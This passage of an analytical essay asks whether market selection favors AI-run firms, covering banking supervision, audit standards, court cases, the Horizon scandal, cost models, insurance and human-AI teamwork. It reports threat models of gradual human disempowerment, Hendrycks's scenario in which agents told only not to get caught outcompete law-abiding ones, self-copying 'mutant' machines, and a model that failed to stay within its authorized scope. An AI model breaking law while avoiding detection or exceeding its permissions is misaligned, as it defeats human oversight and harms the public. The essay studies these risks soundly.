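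None of this is a new legal requirement, but a bank can't easily ignore the questions its examiner is likely to ask. Examiners were already asking these questions before the framework appeared. In October, Reuters reported that American regulators wanted to know whether banks could track and audit their agents' decisions and shut the agents down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

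Under the OCC's framework, testing a system once may not be enough if its output varies or its supplier changes it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Complete logs would give a bank good evidence of its agent's past actions, but without retesting, the bank would have only weak evidence of how the agent will behave next month.

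The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The agency evidently thought readers would want to know that a person had taken responsibility for the text.

### Evidence for an audit

Financial auditors must judge whether a company's accounts contain errors large enough to mislead investors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies. Auditors need "sufficient" and "appropriate" evidence, meaning enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. The PCAOB generally considers evidence from a knowledgeable outside source more reliable than evidence from within the company.

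An agent's log is internal evidence, so an auditor will trust its entry for an $80 refund more if the bank's records show an $80 payment to the same customer. Comparison with a second record is also how Dai and colleagues caught alterations that a hash chain missed. With complete logs, software can check every refund of the year against the bank's records, whereas an auditor working with paper would have to take a sample.

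Auditors also rely on internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors in the accounts or detect them in time. For example, a manager might have to approve every refund above $500. The auditor first asks whether the control would work if people followed it, then tests whether they did. A control has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that it would fail to prevent or detect a large error in the accounts in time. If a company has even one material weakness, the auditor can't call its controls over financial reporting effective.

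The PCAOB's standards treat fully automated controls favorably because a program doesn't make mistakes from fatigue or forgetfulness. An auditor who has tested such a control may rely on that test in later years if the company can show that the program hasn't changed. An ordinary program that blocks refunds larger than the original payment would qualify. A language model that judges whether a refund looks suspicious is a poor fit for this treatment, because its answers can vary and a company that rents it may be unable to prove that the supplier hasn't changed it.

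The auditor could treat the model more like an employee and test a sample of its decisions. If a sample of 25 contains no errors, the auditor can be 90% confident that the error rate is below about 9%. That may be acceptable for a manager whose work other people also check. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need about 300 decisions without an error, by the 3/n rule.

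The standards' wording also assumes that people operate many controls. Auditors must consider whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence. A company can give an agent permission to block a payment, but the agent's competence is harder to establish because success on difficult cases doesn't reliably predict success on easy ones.

Audit regulators have so far focused on how auditors themselves use AI. PCAOB staff interviewed audit firms in 2024, and the firms said that people remained responsible for AI-assisted work and had to review it. In 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on AI in audits, including how to document it. It also found that the largest firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality. The regulators' work barely addresses whether an auditor could approve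 the accounts of a company run mainly by agents, although the ordinary standards on evidence would apply.

The law requires a human to sign some documents. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American listed company must personally certify its financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. In the UK, a named individual must sign a company's audit report on behalf of the audit firm. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. An AI agent could prepare everything these people sign, but they would need enough evidence to be willing to sign it.

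### Deloitte's refund

In 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a government report that contained errors produced with AI. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed a computer system that helps penalize jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published it, Christopher Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

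Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

This was consulting work, not an audit, but it shows where a client places responsibility. The department had licensed the AI tools and hosted them on its own systems, yet Deloitte had to repay money because it had put its name on the report. The case also suggests that checking the references before publication would have helped more than a better log. Anyone who looked them up would have found the problem without a record of the model's reasoning.

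The penalty was a mild form of selection. Deloitte lost part of one fee and suffered bad publicity. A small consultancy that depended on a single client might not have survived the same mistake.

### Who is responsible in court?

Air Canada argued a different position in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim that a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline didn't give this discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

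The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. The conversation took place in 2022, probably before the airline could have used a modern language model, but the same reasoning would apply to one. Moffatt proved his case with a screenshot, so a complete log would have helped him more than the airline. Records of how Air Canada had tested the chatbot might have been more useful to its defense, because the question was whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

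*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time, once within an hour of applying in the middle of the night. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated the rejection of candidates to it. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

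The claim about age can rest on the software's pattern of decisions, even if no one can reconstruct why it rejected any one person. If it passed 40% of younger applicants and 25% of equally qualified older ones, for example, that difference would be evidence. Human recruiters at 100 companies might be just as biased without leaving any record that shows it. Good records can therefore make an AI-run operation easier to sue, even if it behaves no worse than people.

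A firm might respond by keeping fewer records, which is risky because American courts can penalize a company for failing to preserve electronic evidence once it should have expected a lawsuit. But a firm that never logged its agents' reasoning has no record of that reasoning to preserve.

### AI output as evidence

Courts already accept many computer records. If the student sued over the kettle in an American federal court, the shop could offer its log as a business record. A qualified person could certify in writing that the system produces accurate results, so the shop usually wouldn't need to send a witness to explain how it works. This works for facts such as the time of the refusal or the amount of a payment, but the agent's conclusion that the kettle showed signs of use is more like an expert's opinion.

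Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering a human expert's opinion to show that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The rule also covers AI output that the expert relies on, but it doesn't clearly apply if an ordinary witness just reports what the AI concluded. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no federal rule squarely prevents.

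A committee of the federal judiciary proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Critics objected that "machine-generated" could include surveillance footage and location data that courts routinely accept (National Law Review, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Some also feared that only rich litigants could afford the experts needed to defend or attack a complex system.

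In May 2026, the committee declined to recommend the rule and redrafted it. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the new draft covers only evidence produced by artificial intelligence and requires the party using it to give notice. That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commentators wanted unbiased validation tests to be enough without an expert. That could save AI-run firms money, because they could use the same tests of a model in thousands of cases instead of paying an expert to testify in each one.

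Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panelists at a meeting on October 15 still struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. By November, officials were moving toward shelving the AI rulemaking, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years, even if officials revive it.

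Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, points out that nobody can cross-examine an AI process, a difficulty that better records can't remove. Questioning the same model again might not reveal what happened the first time. An expert could instead present repeated tests of the model on altered inputs and answer questions about the tests under oath.

### The Post Office Horizon convictions

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament voted in 1999 to repeal that requirement because it seemed burdensome, and the courts returned to an old presumption that mechanical instruments work properly.

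The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed money as missing when it wasn't. The Post Office held the people who ran the branches liable for these shortfalls and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. In 2010, Seema Misra went to prison while pregnant, although her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about the system's faults.

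The presumption required defendants to raise doubts about Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence defendants needed to do so. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, citing the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose evidence. Parliament quashed hundreds more by legislation in 2024.

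A system can be right nearly all the time even though many of the thefts it reports never happened. Suppose 10,000 branches use an accounting system that wrongly reports a theft at one branch in 1,000 each year, and that it also catches all 20 real thefts. It reports 30 thefts, and a third of the accused are innocent. A jury told only that the system was correct for 99.9% of branches could not work out that proportion.

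The presumption fits language models even worse than it fitted Horizon. A bug in accounting software is a malfunction, but a language model can invent a payment while its hardware and software work as designed, so showing that the computer worked properly doesn't show that its output was true. In January 2025, the UK's Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change how criminal courts treat computer records, and distinguished complex software from simple devices such as breathalyzers.

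Horizon also shows that selection can do little when a powerful organization controls the records. For years, the Post Office passed Hannan and Freeman's test even though its records were wrong, because it could produce consistent accounts and point to proper procedures. It survived the scandal because the government owns it and has paid most of the compensation, which now exceeds £1 billion.

### What AI records can and cannot supply

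The table sorts these demands by what an AI-run operation would need to meet them. Where the law requires a person, one person can often be responsible for thousands of decisions.

| Demand | Can AI records meet it? | What the operation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs kept for six months (AI Act, from December 2027 for uses such as credit) | Yes | Ordinary logging and storage |
| Credit applications kept for 25 months (Regulation B) | Yes | Storage of the application and the information used |
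| Reconstruction of significant actions (OCC framework, not binding) | Yes | Complete logs with the model version, instructions and permissions |
| Actual reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B and the GDPR) | At a cost | A fixed formula for the decision, or repeated tests while the model is available |
| Sufficient and appropriate audit evidence | At a cost | Outside records that auditors can compare with the log |
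| Effective internal controls | At a cost | Ordinary programs for firm limits; large, repeated tests where a model uses judgment |
| Proof that an AI's conclusion is reliable (Rule 702 if an expert relies on it) | At a cost | Validation tests and an expert to explain them |
| Oversight of high-risk systems (AI Act, from December 2027 for uses such as credit) | No, the law requires a person | Trained staff who can intervene and stop the system |
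| Review of a solely automated decision (GDPR, for contracts and consent) | No, the law requires a person | Staff with authority to change the result on request |
| Confirmation of a remote biometric match (AI Act, with some exceptions) | No, the law requires people | Two people for each match |
| Certification of financial reports (Sarbanes-Oxley Act) | No, the law requires people | A chief executive and chief financial officer willing to sign |
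| Signature on a UK audit report | No, the law requires a person | A named auditor |

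## Does the theory predict selection for or against autonomous operation?

Competition can't remove people from tasks where the law requires them, such as certifying a listed company's accounts. Elsewhere, firms can choose how much to let AI systems do alone. Hannan and Freeman's theory can support a prediction that selection will favor autonomy, oppose it, or favor firms that mix AI systems with people, because autonomous operation changes a firm's costs, its rare failures and its records all at once.

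### Why selection might favor autonomy

Because an AI-run routine consists largely of files, a firm can copy a good one much faster than new employees could learn it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) adds that human firms stop growing partly because people pass on information slowly and managers have to watch for shirking. If AI agents largely avoid both problems, a successful autonomous firm could become very large before its rivals imitated it.

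Human approval would remove much of this advantage. If an agent settles a claim in 20 seconds and an employee needs five minutes to check it, the firm can grow only as fast as it can hire checkers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms with strict human oversight will lose to firms that delegate more, and that people could lose control of the economy this way without any AI system seizing it. Such delegation would also change who applies Hannan and Freeman's tests. Employees can refuse to work for an organization they consider erratic or dishonest, but their refusal has little effect on a firm that needs few employees.

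In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes how autonomous operation might spread, in a scenario he calls speculative and far from certain. Firms give their agents different goals and constraints, copy the designs that work best and drop the others. People check the agents' work carefully at first, but stop after months or years in which nothing needed correcting. Firms that delegate to agents outcompete those that refuse. Hendrycks also expects agents with weaker constraints to win, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.

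Firms might well behave this way, but a year without corrections is poor evidence that an agent is safe when severe errors are rare. So even if Hendrycks is right about which firms grow fastest, he could be wrong about which ones still exist 20 years later.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that an argument with such extreme conclusions needs a formal model, which evolutionary biology and economics could both supply. Hadfield and Koh describe one by Ely and Szentes (2023), in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster. If nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly, they take over and human consumption falls to zero. This result supports Hendrycks's argument, but it depends on buyers being unable to tell good machines from bad ones, an assumption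 that better accountability would weaken.

*The Selfish Machine* makes the related objection that even a ruthless market might not favor selfish systems, since people choose which AI systems to keep and can plan ahead and prefer docile, obedient ones. It agrees with Hendrycks, though, that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while agents still made too many severe errors for some kinds of work, competition might never remove people from that work.

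### AI-run corporations

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) predict what selection would produce if the law allowed AI systems to run companies. They propose a new legal entity called an A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. It would own property, make contracts and answer lawsuits in its own name.

An A-corp could act only through a secure digital key. The AI system holding the main key could give others limited permissions, such as spending up to $100, and could withdraw them. Anyone dealing with the A-corp could check these permissions in a public registry, and investigators could trace an action to the key that authorized it.

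Arbel and colleagues base their argument about selection on an AI agent's need for money and computing power to pursue any goal. If the system running an A-corp gives broad permissions to another system with different goals, each has a reason to spend the company's money before the other does. The company soon runs out and can't pay for the computing that runs its managers. An A-corp that shares permissions only with systems it can trust or monitor lasts longer. They conclude that the surviving A-corps would each pursue a coherent set of goals, and would respond to lawsuits and fines because these take away resources.

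This resembles Hannan and Freeman's theory, since stated goals and forms of authority belong to an organization's core. But coherence doesn't guarantee reliability, since an A-corp could pursue one goal consistently for years and still deliver its customers' orders late. The prediction also requires lawmakers to create A-corps. Selection would lead A-corps to avoid harm only if causing it also hurt them.

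### Why selection might oppose autonomy

A firm's survival depends on its worst errors as well as its average performance. One severe error, perhaps repeated by every copy of the same model, can bankrupt a firm after years of cheap and punctual work. If the firm survives, it has to explain the error to regulators, courts and frightened clients, using records that may not show why the agent acted as it did.

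Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, consider reliability a continuing bottleneck. They write that specialized work requires a high success rate with little risk, and that agents are still far from this. They also note that multi-agent systems are easier to manipulate than a single model, because one defective part can affect the others.

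Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an agent's goals to writing a contract. Nobody can write down what an employee should do in every situation, and an AI developer can't write a complete goal for an agent. Human employees fill the gaps with shared norms, but an agent may fill them in ways its owner didn't expect, so the owner can't be sure what it is trying to achieve. Clients who learned this from a disaster could leave every firm that used the same kind of agent, and firms that had kept their employees would gain.

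Better organization might reduce these risks without bringing people back. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system in which one agent drafts a document, a second compares it with the sources and a third judges its argument. The software prevents the third agent from opening the sources, a rule that a human reviewer could break. Over 474 small projects, the second agent classified 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed 69% of the projects at an average cost of $0.29 per completed project, far less than an employee would charge to check the work. These results come from observation rather than a controlled experiment. All the agents used the same family of models, so they may have shared blind spots. The system also drafted the paper, under Waites's direction.

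### A condition for autonomy to gain

A firm can also let AI systems handle cases in which errors cost little and keep people for the rest. Whether this is better than full autonomy depends on how the savings compare with the risks. Autonomous operation gives a firm an advantage over a human one if

s > (pₐ − pₕ)·L + v + a

- s is the saving per task.
- pₐ and pₕ are the chances of a severe error per task when an AI system acts alone and when people do the work.
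- L is the cost of a severe error to the firm.
- v is the amount per task that customers would pay to avoid the extra variation in results.
- a is the extra cost per task of accounting for the AI system's decisions.

Suppose autonomy saves $3.50 per task, about five minutes of an employee's time at $42 an hour. The AI system makes a severe error in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and people in 1 of every 20,000, so autonomy adds one severe error per 20,000 tasks. If v and a are zero, the result depends on the cost of an error.

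| Cost of a severe error | Extra expected loss per task | Net gain from autonomy per task |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| $70,000 | $3.50 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $5.00 | −$1.50 |

The other two terms can reverse a favorable result. If a severe error costs $20,000, customers would pay $2 per task for steadier service, and accountability costs an extra 80 cents, then autonomy is 30 cents per task worse. Either term can also be negative, which favors autonomy. An AI system may be steadier than the people it replaces or keep cheaper records, and customers may prefer erratic results in a contest that rewards variance.

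The most important term may be the difference between the error rates. If the AI system's error rate fell to 1 in 40,000, half the human rate, autonomy would reduce the expected loss. The net gain would be $4 per task when an error costs $20,000 and $6 when it costs $100,000. Selection would then remove people fastest from the most dangerous work. Waymo's crash record suggests that driving in some cities may already fit this pattern.

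The condition compares averages, so it can leave out the risk of bankruptcy for a young firm with little money. Suppose a severe error costs $60,000, enough to bankrupt a new firm. Autonomy still gains 50 cents per task on average, but over the first 2,000 tasks an autonomous firm has an 18% chance of going bankrupt this way, compared with about 10% for a human-run one. Outsiders also test new organizations hardest, which gives a new firm another reason to start with people.

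The firm also has to estimate error rates that it can hardly observe. By the 3/n rule, it would need 60,000 tasks without a severe error to show that the AI system's rate is below 1 in 20,000. Until then, two sensible managers could reach opposite conclusions from the same record.

### When a mixed operation wins

Suppose a firm handles 1,000 tasks. A severe error would cost $20,000 in 900 of them and $1 million in the other 100. With the original error rates, full autonomy gains $2,250 on the lower-risk tasks but loses $4,650 on the higher-risk ones, so the firm would do better using people for every task. If it can send only the higher-risk tasks to people, it keeps the $2,250 gain, so sorting the tasks is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $2.25 per task.

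The mixed operation's advantage depends on sorting cases accurately. If the firm mistakenly sent half of the dangerous cases to the AI system, it would lose about $2,325 on them, slightly more than its whole gain. The mixed operation also has little advantage over full autonomy when error costs differ less between cases. If an error in the 100 worst cases cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, full autonomy would gain $2,100 and the mixed operation $2,250, so sorting would add only 15 cents per task.

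### Losses that fall on outsiders

Selection responds to the losses a firm bears, which may be much smaller than the losses it causes. Suppose a severe error does $100,000 of damage, but the firm pays only a fifth of it because it has few assets or its victims can't prove who was responsible. Its extra expected loss falls from $5 per task to $1. Autonomy now earns it $2.50 per task, while outsiders lose an average of $4. The firm has an advantage over its rivals even though society as a whole loses an average of $1.50 per task.

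Different liability rules for people and AI systems could distort selection further. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and agents often behave in ways their users don't foresee. Suppose a firm pays for all the damage its employees do but only 40% of the damage its agents do. If employees make a $100,000 error once in 20,000 tasks and agents make one twice as often, the firm's expected cost is $5 per task with employees and $4 with agents. The firm would save money by switching to agents, even though the expected damage would double. The tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected an argument that would have had this effect.

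Arbel and colleagues note that markets can't protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, because the pedestrian never chose to deal with its operator. They would eventually require AI agents that take public actions to work through registered A-corps. To encourage people to use the system, they would give the owners of A-corps limited liability, at least at first. Victims could then go unpaid when damage exceeds an A-corp's assets, though courts could still hold the owners of an underfunded A-corp personally liable. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

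They also address the worry that successful A-corps would accelerate the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They reply that AI will probably earn a growing share of income anyway, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This answers the concern about inequality better than the concern about control, since voters would still have to pass such taxes over the opposition of very rich companies.

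### Selection inside the firm

Agents within a firm also compete with each other. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) adapts the Price equation, which divides evolutionary change into selection between groups and selection within them. The adapted version has separate terms for people, AI agents and their effects on each other.

Selection within firms and selection between firms can work in opposite directions. Suppose two firms each have ten sales agents. Eight agents at the first firm and two at the second are pushy, and the rest are careful. Pushy agents close more sales, so each firm makes 20% more copies of them than of careful agents. Their share rises from 80% to 83% at the first firm and from 20% to 23% at the second. But customers dislike pushy agents, so the first firm shrinks to six agents and the second grows to 14. Across both firms, the pushy share falls from 50% to 41%.

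If customers had reacted more slowly, pushy agents would have spread. A firm can change its agents every day, while customers may take years to leave, so selection within firms could easily be faster than selection between them. Hendrycks's prediction about weakly constrained agents is most plausible when selection within firms is faster.

### Customers

Customers' reactions to AI errors affect v. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. An AI-run firm may therefore lose more customers than a human-run firm after the same error. The aversion isn't universal, though. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that participants often followed advice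 more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm.

A field experiment suggests that customers may select against automation mainly when they know about it. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as skilled employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot reduced purchases by almost 80%. These chatbots preceded modern language models, and people may since have become used to AI. But the result shows why a firm might hide its automation, which would keep customers from selecting against it.

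A 2024 Gartner survey of 5,728 customers found that 64% would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and 53% would consider switching to a competitor over it. Fewer may actually switch, since changing banks, for example, takes effort. A small human role may also be enough to reassure people. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

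### Insurers and investors

Insurance could correct selection's tendency to reward risks that haven't yet caused a loss. If a severe error costs $100,000, the expected loss per task is $10 for the AI system and $5 for people. If an insurer adds 30% for its own costs and profit, the premiums are $13 and $6.50. The autonomous firm then pays $6.50 more per task from the first day, which exceeds its saving of $3.50. It therefore no longer looks more profitable in the years before an accident.

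This works only if insurers can estimate the risk and sell the cover. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Insurers particularly fear faults shared across many AI systems, because they can pay for one large loss more easily than for thousands of losses on the same day.

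Other insurers see AI risk as a new market. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, a company called Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in its initial assessment. Such a policy puts a price on something close to what Hannan and Freeman call reliability. These products are too new to show whether insurers can price rare disasters. A firm that can't get cover may keep its employees or take the risk uninsured.

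There is less evidence about investors. The Conference Board reported in 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material risk from AI, up from 12% in 2023. Investors can act on these disclosures, but many may be standard wording that lawyers added to every report. Investors who don't ask how a firm limits its losses may reward autonomy too early because the firm has a clean record.

### Developers

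Developers can stop a model before customers can reject it. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. This fits the argument in *The Selfish Machine* that people can select for obedience in advance.

But OpenAI rejected one model, not autonomous operation. Developers also compete to sell agents that need less supervision, as the change to Claude Code's default mode illustrates. Their selection may therefore favor agents that stay within limits, since people can leave those agents alone. This selection would be much less effective if a competitor released a model with the same fault, or if the fault appeared only after release.

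### Adoption and reversals

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. "Scaling" can include agents that need approval for every action, so the survey doesn't measure autonomy. The flat profit figure may mean that the agents don't help much, or that firms need more than a year to benefit.

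Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a partial reversal. In February 2024, it announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept the assistant, and by November 2025 it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. By the company's own figures, this was a mixed operation in which the assistant's share of the work kept growing.

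Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts in August 2025, shortly after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced the number of calls its staff handled, but the union said calls were increasing and managers were offering staff overtime. The bank admitted it had not properly considered the business's needs. More broadly, a survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence found that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI projects in 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. Many of these projects were probably trials that never ran anything important.

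None of this is evidence about survival yet. An adoption rate of 40% is compatible with all three predictions. Firms may adopt agents because investors expect it or because competitors have done so, as Meyer and Rowan would predict. Ecologists would say that a firm that brings back its employees is adapting, and would count it as selection only if the firm lost resources to rivals or closed. To test the theory, researchers would have to follow similar firms that give agents different degrees of autonomy for years and compare how many failed.

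### Do people improve the result?

Mixed operations win only if people improve the decisions they take part in. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second difference was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

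When people were better than the AI system at a task, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI system was better, adding people made the results worse. This difference, which the average doesn't show, matters for where firms place people. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that required a decision, while there were signs of a gain in tasks that involved creating something. Hadfield and Koh cite a similar result from a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in which leaving the whole task to AI worked better than combining it with people.

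A model by Zhong (2025), which Hadfield and Koh also describe, helps explain this. Each reviewer in a chain corrects some wrong answers and spoils some correct ones, and the reviewer with the highest ratio of the first rate to the second should decide last. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong. An AI system corrects 60% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of correct ones, a ratio of 20. A person corrects 50% and spoils 2%, a ratio of 25. If the person decides last, 5.2% of final answers are wrong, compared with 5.5% if the AI system does. If the AI system spoiled only 1% of correct answers, its ratio would be 60 and it should decide last, leaving 3.7% wrong instead of 4.4%.

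Once an AI system is accurate enough, the same person can add more errors than they remove. If the system gets only 2% of answers wrong, the person corrects half of those but introduces errors into 2% of the correct answers, and the error rate rises to about 3%. Requiring a person to approve everything could therefore make a firm less reliable as well as slower.

These experiments are a strong argument against requiring human approval for every action, but a much weaker one against mixed operations. Most of them gave people and AI the same task, and very few assigned each a different part of the work. They also measured average performance, but a reviewer who makes a few routine answers worse and stops one mistaken payment of $2 million may be well worth the wages. The firm should have that reviewer check large payments and let routine refunds go through without review.

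### Predictions for different industries

The table applies the four conditions under which Hannan and Freeman expect intense demands for accountability (information-loaded products, substantial risk, long-term relations and political purposes) to six operations. The predictions are inferences from the theory and the cost condition, and better AI systems could change several of them.

| Operation | Conditions that apply | Likely direction of selection |
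|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions for an online shop | Information | For autonomy |
| Payroll bureau | Long-term relations; some risk | For ordinary programs, with people or agents handling exceptions |
| Medical advice line | Information, risk and often long-term relations | For a mixed operation |
| Driverless taxis | Risk; political in some cities | For autonomy if crash rates stay below those of people |
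| Choosing scripts at a film studio | Information | Neither, because a few great successes matter more than consistency |
| Deciding claims for state benefits | All four | Strong demands for accountability, but weak selection |

Strong demands for accountability favor whichever operation can give the better account of what it did, which may not be the one run by people. A driverless taxi records every crash in detail, while a human driver may remember little and have a reason to lie. People have the advantage mainly when outsiders ask for reasons or want someone to take responsibility.

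The product descriptions and the medical advice line are both loaded with information, but an error in a lamp's description might cost the price of one return, while an error about chest pain can kill a patient. Patients may also use the line for years and can rarely judge its advice, so they rely on its reputation and on the clinicians who vouch for it. Selection would probably still work against a line that paid nurses to book appointments.

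The benefits office is the hardest case for the theory. Its claimants can't switch to another provider, and the government won't let it go bankrupt. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation, not a language model, to unlawfully claim about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people who had received benefits. Courts and political pressure ended the scheme in 2020, but the agency that ran it continued under a new name.
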